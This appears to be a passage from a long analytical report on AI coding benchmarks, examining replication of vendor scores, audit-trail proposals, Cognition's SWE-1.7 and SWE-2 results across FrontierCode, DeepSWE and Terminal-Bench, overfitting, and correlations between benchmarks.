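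Older results are similar. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard got 29.8% for GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI had reported 33.2% for the best of several harnesses. It got 38.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and other teams got between 33.6% and 63.4% with the same model in nine harnesses. Neither result shows that anyone misreported a score.

These comparisons are too few to establish a general rate of agreement. But they suggest that reruns in the vendor's own harness tend to produce scores close to the published figure, and that larger gaps usually have an identifiable cause, such as a different harness, a different version of the model, or the model having access to the answer.

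### Obstacles to replication

Private tasks protect a benchmark against contamination, but they prevent outsiders from checking it. A reader can't tell whether FrontierCode's instructions are clear or a blocker is unreasonable, the way OpenAI's auditors could with SWE-bench. Publishing the tasks would allow such checks but would also let the solutions into future training data.

Even private tasks don't stay entirely private, because an evaluator who tests Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's service has to send the task descriptions to Anthropic's computers. Singh and colleagues describe the same situation on Chatbot Arena, where a company that serves its own model receives every question users ask that model. An agreement can forbid the company to train on this material, but the evaluator has to trust the company to comply.

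Giving a third party access under a confidentiality agreement is a reasonable compromise, and Cognition's arrangement with Artificial Analysis comes close to it. However, the benchmark's owner can decide who gets access, and the outsider may have to make changes that affect the score. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts per task where Cognition makes five, and a different judge model could mark the same patch differently. If Artificial Analysis scored a model 2 points lower than Cognition did, either change could explain the gap.

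An outside evaluator, like a vendor that reruns a rival's model, can get a low score by setting up the model badly. Some setup choices are easy to overlook, such as how to handle blocked requests. The Artificial Analysis index includes security tasks, which some companies' safety systems block. Artificial Analysis repeats a blocked attempt up to ten times and records a zero only if every attempt fails. An evaluator who gave up after the first refusal would measure the safety filter more than the model's ability.

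Reruns have become more expensive as agents have become more capable. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard paid $67 to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or about 13 cents per task. Its later runs with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 cost about $27 per task, roughly 200 times as much. Part of that increase comes from the more elaborate harness. At $27 per task, five runs on the 100 tasks of FrontierCode Main would cost $13,500 for one model at one reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis has to pay for 966 attempts for each agent it adds to its index, three on each of 322 tasks.

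If a model runs only on its maker's computers, outsiders can't test it after the maker withdraws it. Cognition has already released two successors to SWE-1.7, and once it withdraws the older model, nobody else will be able to repeat the July result. Models that anyone can download, such as IQuest-Coder, don't have this problem.

### What a checkable report contains

Ganhotra proposes a simple rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a benchmark score would also have to publish:

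- how people reviewed the benchmark, and what they removed
- which details the tests require without the task mentioning them
- what the evaluator did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains
- a second score for the cleaner part of the benchmark, if part of it is cleaner than the rest

He also wants the rule to cover companies' internal benchmarks, and criticises OpenAI for publishing the findings of its SWE-Bench Pro audit without identifying the tasks it had labelled as broken. Without those labels, nobody else can calculate a model's score on the sound tasks.

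Cognition has published some of this for FrontierCode, including its review process and its penalty for looking up solutions. On these points, FrontierCode is better documented than the internal benchmarks that Ganhotra criticises.

His list mainly concerns the quality of the benchmark, however, and would not have prevented the confusion over o3 or the error in IQuest-Coder's score. Preventing such problems also requires information about the runs. A vendor should state the exact model version, whether customers can use it, and how many versions were tested on the benchmark before that one was chosen. It should also report the harness, the reasoning effort, the time and token limits, the number of runs and any omitted tasks, and publish the result of every run on every task, along with the patches and logs.

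Epoch AI's SWE-bench page comes close to this standard. It links to the full instructions in a public log viewer and gives the token limits and the reasons for excluding particular tasks. It also has a dated list of changes, each with a version number and a note on whether the change should affect scores. This list shows that results from before and after 12 February 2026 are not comparable.

Task-by-task results are especially valuable because others can use them for analyses that the publisher never planned. Liu and colleagues' audit of the SWE-bench leaderboards, for example, depended on them.

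A company can publish detailed results without revealing private tasks. For the SWE-1.7 launch table, Cognition could replace the names of FrontierCode's tasks with numbers and release each model's result on each task for every run. With eight models, 100 tasks and five runs, the file would contain 4,000 results. Anyone could use it to calculate the paired standard error of the gap between SWE-1.7 and GPT-5.5, or to check whether the table's FrontierCode column contains pass rates or rubric scores.

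Outsiders need the tasks and SWE-1.7's patches to check the grading. Cognition's public leaderboard now uses FrontierCode 2.0, so keeping version 1.1's tasks private matters less. If the new version doesn't reuse those tasks, Cognition could release them with the patches, and outsiders could then check the 42.3% score by regrading the patches without running the model.

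## Whether success on one task set carries over to others

The seventh premise behind a frontier-level claim is that results would be similar on other tasks. If so, SWE-1.7, which came within a point of GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode Main, should also come close on programming tasks from other sources. Cognition's later launches provide a way to check this, because the company kept testing its models on several benchmarks and published the bad results along with the good ones.

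### SWE-1.7 on DeepSWE

When Cognition launched SWE-2, the successor to SWE-1.7, in September 2026, it gave SWE-1.7's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark missing from the July table. DeepSWE, made by the company Datacurve, covers five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, which makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. Agents work without internet access, and the tests check what the code does without requiring a particular implementation.

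SWE-1.7 scored 37.7% on version 1.1. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) has results for two of its rivals and for Kimi K2.7 Code, the model it was built from:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-1.7 | 42.3% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.0% | 67% |
| Opus 4.8 | 46.5% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 31% |

SWE-1.7 trails GPT-5.5 by 0.7 points on FrontierCode and by 29 points on DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, which gives the difference a standard error of about 6.4 points, so chance can't explain the 29-point gap. The harness may explain some of it, since Datacurve ran the rival models in mini-SWE-agent and Cognition did not name the harness it used for SWE-1.7. But a company is unlikely to choose a setup that lowers its own model's score by 29 points.

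Datacurve's DeepSWE 1.1 results are dated 14 June, 24 days before SWE-1.7 launched. Version 1.0 had the same tasks and gave similar scores, 70% for GPT-5.5 and 58% for Opus 4.8. Cognition could therefore have included DeepSWE in its launch table, though there's no evidence that it ran the benchmark in July and held back the result. Adding DeepSWE to the three benchmarks in the July table changes SWE-1.7's combined z-score against GPT-5.5 from −0.22, which is no clear difference, to about −2.5, a clear deficit.

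Cognition's training doesn't seem to have caused this weakness. Before the training, Kimi K2.7 Code already scored 70% as high as GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode but only 46% as high on DeepSWE. The training raised its scores by 12 points on FrontierCode and 7 on DeepSWE.

### SWE-2 and Fable 5.1

Cognition trained SWE-2 by reinforcement learning from Kimi K3, a newer and much larger model by Moonshot AI. The launch table covers four benchmarks:

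| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 73.0% | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 50.9% | 67.4% | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 74.1% | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 47.5% | 72.7% | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 48.0% | 67.5% | 88.4% | 20.3% |
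| SWE-1.7 (Cognition) | 42.0% | 37.7% | 81.5% | 7.6% |

SWE-2 is about level with Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and ahead of it on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it scores less than half as high on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition wrote that SWE-2 matches Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode and DeepSWE, which is accurate but would not have been if Cognition had left out the benchmark names.

The two versions of Terminal-Bench give such different results partly because the older one is nearly solved. Apart from SWE-1.7, the models in the table are within 4.5 points of each other on version 2.1, but they are spread over almost 38 points on version 4.

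Terminal-Bench 4 also tests a different kind of work from FrontierCode. One task is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt describes the required behaviour in detail, including unusual inputs, and requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. FrontierCode's prompts are shorter and leave the model to infer much of what the maintainer wants. Cognition considers Terminal-Bench 4 a great benchmark "for isolating pure model intelligence". If so, it is the most relevant column for a claim of "frontier intelligence", and Cognition's models do worst on it.

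SWE-2 improved on Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on FrontierCode, 4.5 on DeepSWE, 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 5.8 on Terminal-Bench 4. Cognition's training therefore helped about equally on all four benchmarks. But it was not the main reason for SWE-2's 35-point lead over SWE-1.7 on DeepSWE, because Kimi K3 itself scores about 37 points higher than Kimi K2.7 Code.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Seven weeks after launching SWE-2, Cognition replaced the benchmark on which the model had done well. FrontierCode 2.0 draws its tasks from 55% more projects and includes more kinds of work, such as security patches and performance improvements. Its reference solutions change on average 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and the codebases are 25% larger. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, up from 60% in the first version, so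 memorizing the original fix is less likely to be enough.

The grading is stricter too. Tasks have 43% more blockers, which are criteria an attempt must meet to score anything. Cognition also put more weight on "thoroughness", meaning requirements that a good programmer would infer from the prompt and the existing code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

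Cognition published scores on both versions for eight models, each at its best reasoning effort. The last column is the new score divided by the old one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 Main | FrontierCode 2.0 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 80% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 55% |
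| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 52% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 44% |

SWE-2 falls from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0, and its gap behind GPT-6 Astra grows from 3.3 points to 18.9. The only other change in the order is that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash swap the last two places.

### Why SWE-2 fell

All eight models scored lower on version 2.0, and the weaker ones lost a larger share of their scores. This is normal for a harder test, and the same thing happened on the hardest subset of the original FrontierCode.

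A straight line fitted through the other seven models' scores gives an estimate of how much of SWE-2's fall is due to the harder test. Each extra point on version 1.1 goes with about 2.6 extra points on version 2.0, and all seven models are within 1.6 points of the line. SWE-2 scored 50.0% on version 1.1, so the line predicts 33.6% on version 2.0, but it scored 23.9%. By this estimate, the harder test accounts for about 16 of the 26 points SWE-2 lost, and about 10 remain unexplained.

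Seven models is a small sample for this kind of estimate. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports scores on both versions for three more models in roughly the same range: SWE-2 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. With these included, the prediction for SWE-2 is still about 34%, and no other model's score differs from its prediction by more than about 5 points.

Overfitting could explain the remaining 10 points. A model overfits when it learns features of one set of tasks that don't help on others, which can happen without training on the benchmark itself. Cognition applied FrontierCode's principles of good engineering when it trained SWE-1.7, and it built SWE-2 with the same basic recipe. If SWE-2's training tasks resembled FrontierCode 1.1 in style, or if Cognition judged training methods partly by their FrontierCode scores, SWE-2 would have improved more on that kind of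 task than on others.

The comparison with Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. SWE-2 kept 48% of its version 1.1 score on version 2.0, while Kimi K3 kept only 40%. SWE-2 led by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0. If the training had taught SWE-2 only the peculiarities of version 1.1, the two models would have scored about the same on version 2.0.

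SWE-2 may still be slightly overfitted to version 1.1. Based on a line fitted to the other seven models' scores, its 23.9% on version 2.0 corresponds to about 46.3% on version 1.1. SWE-2 scored 3.7 points higher than that, so more than half of its 5.8-point gain over Kimi K3 might be specific to version 1.1.

Another possibility is that SWE-2 lacks skills to which version 2.0 gives more weight, such as thoroughness. When Cognition trained SWE-2, it rewarded success but subtracted a penalty for cost:

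R = S − λC

S is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, C is the attempt's cost, and λ sets the size of the penalty at each reasoning effort. At medium effort, SWE-2 typically makes its first real edit after 18 steps, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7. Cognition presents this as a gain in efficiency, and SWE-2 at medium effort scores higher than SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1. But an agent that explores less of the code could be more likely to miss a second copy of a bug. This is only a guess, and Kimi K3, which didn't have this training, lost an even larger share of its score. Cognition could test this by regrading the patches without the thoroughness criteria and seeing whether SWE-2 moves back up.

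Luck may also have contributed to the shortfall. The line is so steep that 3.7 points of good luck on version 1.1 would explain all of it. That much luck would not be surprising, because the estimated standard error of a difference between two models, on 100 tasks with five runs each, is 3.9 points, as calculated earlier. But if luck of that size were common, the other seven models would probably not have landed so close to the line.

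SWE-2's fall from third to sixth exaggerates the change, because the models' scores were close. On version 1.1, SWE-2 led Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder by 2.4 to 3.0 points, so a small advantage specific to that version was enough to put it ahead of all three. On version 2.0, it trails Muse Wonder by 0.4 points. The 10-point shortfall is better evidence than the change in rank that SWE-2's FrontierCode 1.1 score made it look stronger than it was. Overfitting, missing skills and luck could all have contributed, but the published totals don't show how much each did.

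### SWE-2 Flash and SWE-2.1

Changing the task set can also make a smaller model look better. SWE-2 Flash, released on 4 November, is about a tenth of the size of SWE-2 and uses a different base model, Inkling-Small by Thinking Machines. Judged on FrontierCode 2.0 alone, it would appear to have caught up with SWE-2, scoring 24.0% to the larger model's 23.8%.

SWE-2 leads SWE-2 Flash on the other seven of the eight benchmarks Cognition reported. The lead is under 1 point on SWE-Bench Pro v2 Hard, 4.5 points on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 12.9 points on DeepSWE. SWE-2 Flash may be good enough for many everyday jobs at a fifth of the price, but it isn't generally as capable as SWE-2.

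SWE-2.1 followed on 24 November. Cognition trained it from Kimi K3, like SWE-2, but on a wider range of tasks, including science, cybersecurity and making programs run faster. Some of the results are:

| Benchmark | SWE-2 | SWE-2.1 | Kimi K3.1 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 24.1% | 41.3% | 19.9% | 47.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 24.2% | 50.0% | 59.7% | 65.8% |
| ProgramBench | 17.0% | 44.0% | 31.5% | 65.0% |
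| SWE-Atlas QA | 63.7% | 71.0% | 70.2% | 77.4% |
| SWE Marathon v1.2 | 32.5% | 54.9% | 38.8% | 73.1% |

SWE-2.1 beats SWE-2 on all five benchmarks, by 7 to 27 points. Improvements this broad are hard to explain by overfitting to any one benchmark. They also suggest that training on more varied tasks helps. However, Cognition also trained the model for much longer and improved its training algorithms, so the effect of variety alone is unknown.

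How close SWE-2.1 is to the frontier still depends on the benchmark. It trails Opus 5.5 by about 6 points on FrontierCode 2.0 and SWE-Atlas QA, 16 on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 18 on SWE Marathon and 21 on ProgramBench. In July, FrontierCode results suggested that a new Cognition model nearly matched the best models. In November, they would suggest almost the same thing, but results on Terminal-Bench, SWE Marathon and ProgramBench would not.

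Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 shows the opposite pattern, beating SWE-2.1 by almost 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1 but scoring less than half as much on FrontierCode 2.0. Someone choosing between the two models would need to know whether their work is more like carefully specified technical problems or changes that a maintainer has to accept.

FrontierCode 2.0 was a fairly independent check on SWE-2, because Cognition released SWE-2 before the benchmark. It is a weaker check on SWE-2.1, because Cognition had the new tasks and criteria while developing that model. The tasks and criteria could have influenced Cognition's decisions even if it never trained the model on them.

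### Experiments on training for one kind of task

Cognition's models show that scores can fail to carry over, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of training. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested that effect directly in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*. They define general coding capability as whatever makes a model that does well on one programming task tend to do well on others. SWE-bench scores also reflect narrower skills, such as searching a codebase or following a particular workflow, so a higher score after training could mean that only those skills have improved.

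If training on SWE-bench-style tasks improves general ability, it should also help with other work on the same code. The researchers took one version of Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified, and built three kinds of task from it:

- In method generation, the model writes a missing function from a description.
- In method completion, it gets the first half of a function and writes the rest.
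- In program repair, it gets a file with one broken function and the error messages, and has to find and fix the function.

Shibaev and colleagues used the same 359 functions for each kind of task and graded the answers with Django's own tests. They also used 341 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained programming puzzles. They took seven publicly available models that other teams had trained to resolve GitHub issues and compared them with the general models those teams had started from.

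| Benchmark | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Range of changes, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7 | 0 | +13.4 to +33.2 |
| Method generation | 6 | 1 | −47.1 to +4.7 |
| Method completion | 1 | 6 | −48.8 to +0.8 |
| Program repair | 1 | 6 | −33.4 to +4.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2 | 5 | −8.5 to +2.1 |

All seven models had improved greatly on SWE-bench, but their scores on other tasks fell in 18 of 28 comparisons. In a second experiment, the researchers trained two models themselves, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on each of the three Django tasks in turn. Every model improved by 5 to 23 points on the task it was trained on, but scores on the other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

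These counts are better evidence that the training failed to help elsewhere than that it did harm. If each comparison were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 would happen about 19% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about 10% of the time. Shibaev and colleagues interpret their results the same way and caution against drawing strong conclusions from small changes, because each model attempted each task only once.

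Some of the largest losses have little to do with programming ability. On method generation, one 7-billion-parameter model fell from 52.9% to 5.9%, mainly because it wrapped its answers in the format it had learned as an agent, which the grader couldn't parse. A 32-billion-parameter model trained in the same way kept to the requested format and improved slightly, from 64.1% to 66.6%. Across the three Django tasks, format and parsing errors caused 47% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, and mistakes in the code itself caused the other 53%.

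A further test supports the idea that the models had learned a way of working. Shibaev and colleagues ran the larger model in the SWE-agent harness with a limit of ten steps, and it solved 39.6% of the method generation tasks, compared with 8.6% for the model it was trained from. Without the harness, the two were only 2.5 points apart. The training had greatly improved the model's use of that harness but made little difference to how well it wrote Django functions.

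The study provides limited evidence about frontier models because the models it trained are small and old by late 2026 standards, and larger models may generalise better from the same kind of training. Most of the tests also required a single answer without tools, which is not how people use coding agents. One of the seven models, DeepSWE-Preview (unrelated to Datacurve's benchmark), improved on three of the four other benchmarks, though two of those gains were under a point. Its developers used reinforcement learning, as Cognition does, but one model is too few to show that the method caused the gains.

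Even strong general models can score about the same on one task and very differently on another. In the same study, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.0% and 78.3% on method completion, but 79.7% and 61.0% on program repair, even though both tasks used the same functions from the same project. Testing only completion would have missed the 18.7-point difference on repair.

### Correlation between benchmarks

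There is also good evidence that benchmark scores carry over. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks rank models in the same order, around 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median across Epoch AI's pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) similarly found that all 28 correlations between eight benchmarks were positive, using data on models released from 2019 to 2025.

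Epoch AI uses this agreement to combine results from 59 benchmarks into one index covering 264 models. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, the method gives each model a single capability number, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

so a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. A steep slope means that small differences in capability produce large differences in score. In these terms, FrontierCode 2.0 is both harder and steeper than version 1.1, and a single capability number per model describes seven of the eight models in Cognition's comparison well. SWE-2 is the exception.

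The correlation between the two FrontierCode versions barely reflects that exception. SWE-2's rank changes by three places and five other models move by one, so Σd² is 14 and the correlation is 0.83. That is higher than Epoch AI's median, even though SWE-2 is no longer among the leaders.

A rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Among the seven models in the SWE-2 launch table, the rank correlation between FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4 is 0.82. SWE-2 ranks third and fourth on them, respectively, but its gap to Fable 5.1 grows from 0.9 points to 28.5.

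Correlations between benchmarks also depend on the range of models compared. Epoch AI points out that a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any benchmark, so including both raises the correlations. Suppose that general ability accounts for 73% of the variance in scores on each of two benchmarks and the rest is specific to each one. The Pearson correlation between them is then 0.73. In a group of models whose abilities are spread half as widely, the variance due to ability falls to a quarter while the benchmark-specific variance stays the same, and the correlation drops to 0.40.

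Cognition's figures for nine models in the SWE-2 Flash launch table show the same effect. The rank correlation between FrontierCode 2.0 and DeepSWE is 0.42, but it falls to −0.21 without the two models that score lowest on both benchmarks. Of the remaining seven, Claude Haiku 5.5 ranks first on FrontierCode 2.0 and last on DeepSWE. Seven models are too few to conclude that the benchmarks are unrelated, but judging whether a new model is at the frontier means comparing it with a similarly small group of close rivals. High correlations across hundreds of models are least helpful for that comparison.

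Researchers also disagree about how many abilities lie behind the scores. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that studies have found one, two or three, depending on the models and benchmarks included. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general component explains about half the variance in scores. A second, much weaker component separates models that work well as agents from those that are better at vision and mathematics. The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Claude, which fits Anthropic's focus on agents for coding.

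The article gives two possible reasons for the general component. In a "deep" world, all the tasks depend on one underlying ability, so a model that improves on one improves on the others. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on all of them at once. Scores would be strongly correlated in both worlds, but in the contingent one, a model trained on only one kind of task would be good at only that kind.

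A correlation between test scores across models can fail for a model tuned to one test. Children with large vocabularies also tend to read well, but a child who memorises the words on a vocabulary test gets a higher score without becoming a better reader. The correlation describes children who haven't prepared for that test. The seven models that Shibaev and colleagues tested had been tuned to SWE-bench, and their scores on it rose by up to 33 points with little or no improvement on other tasks.
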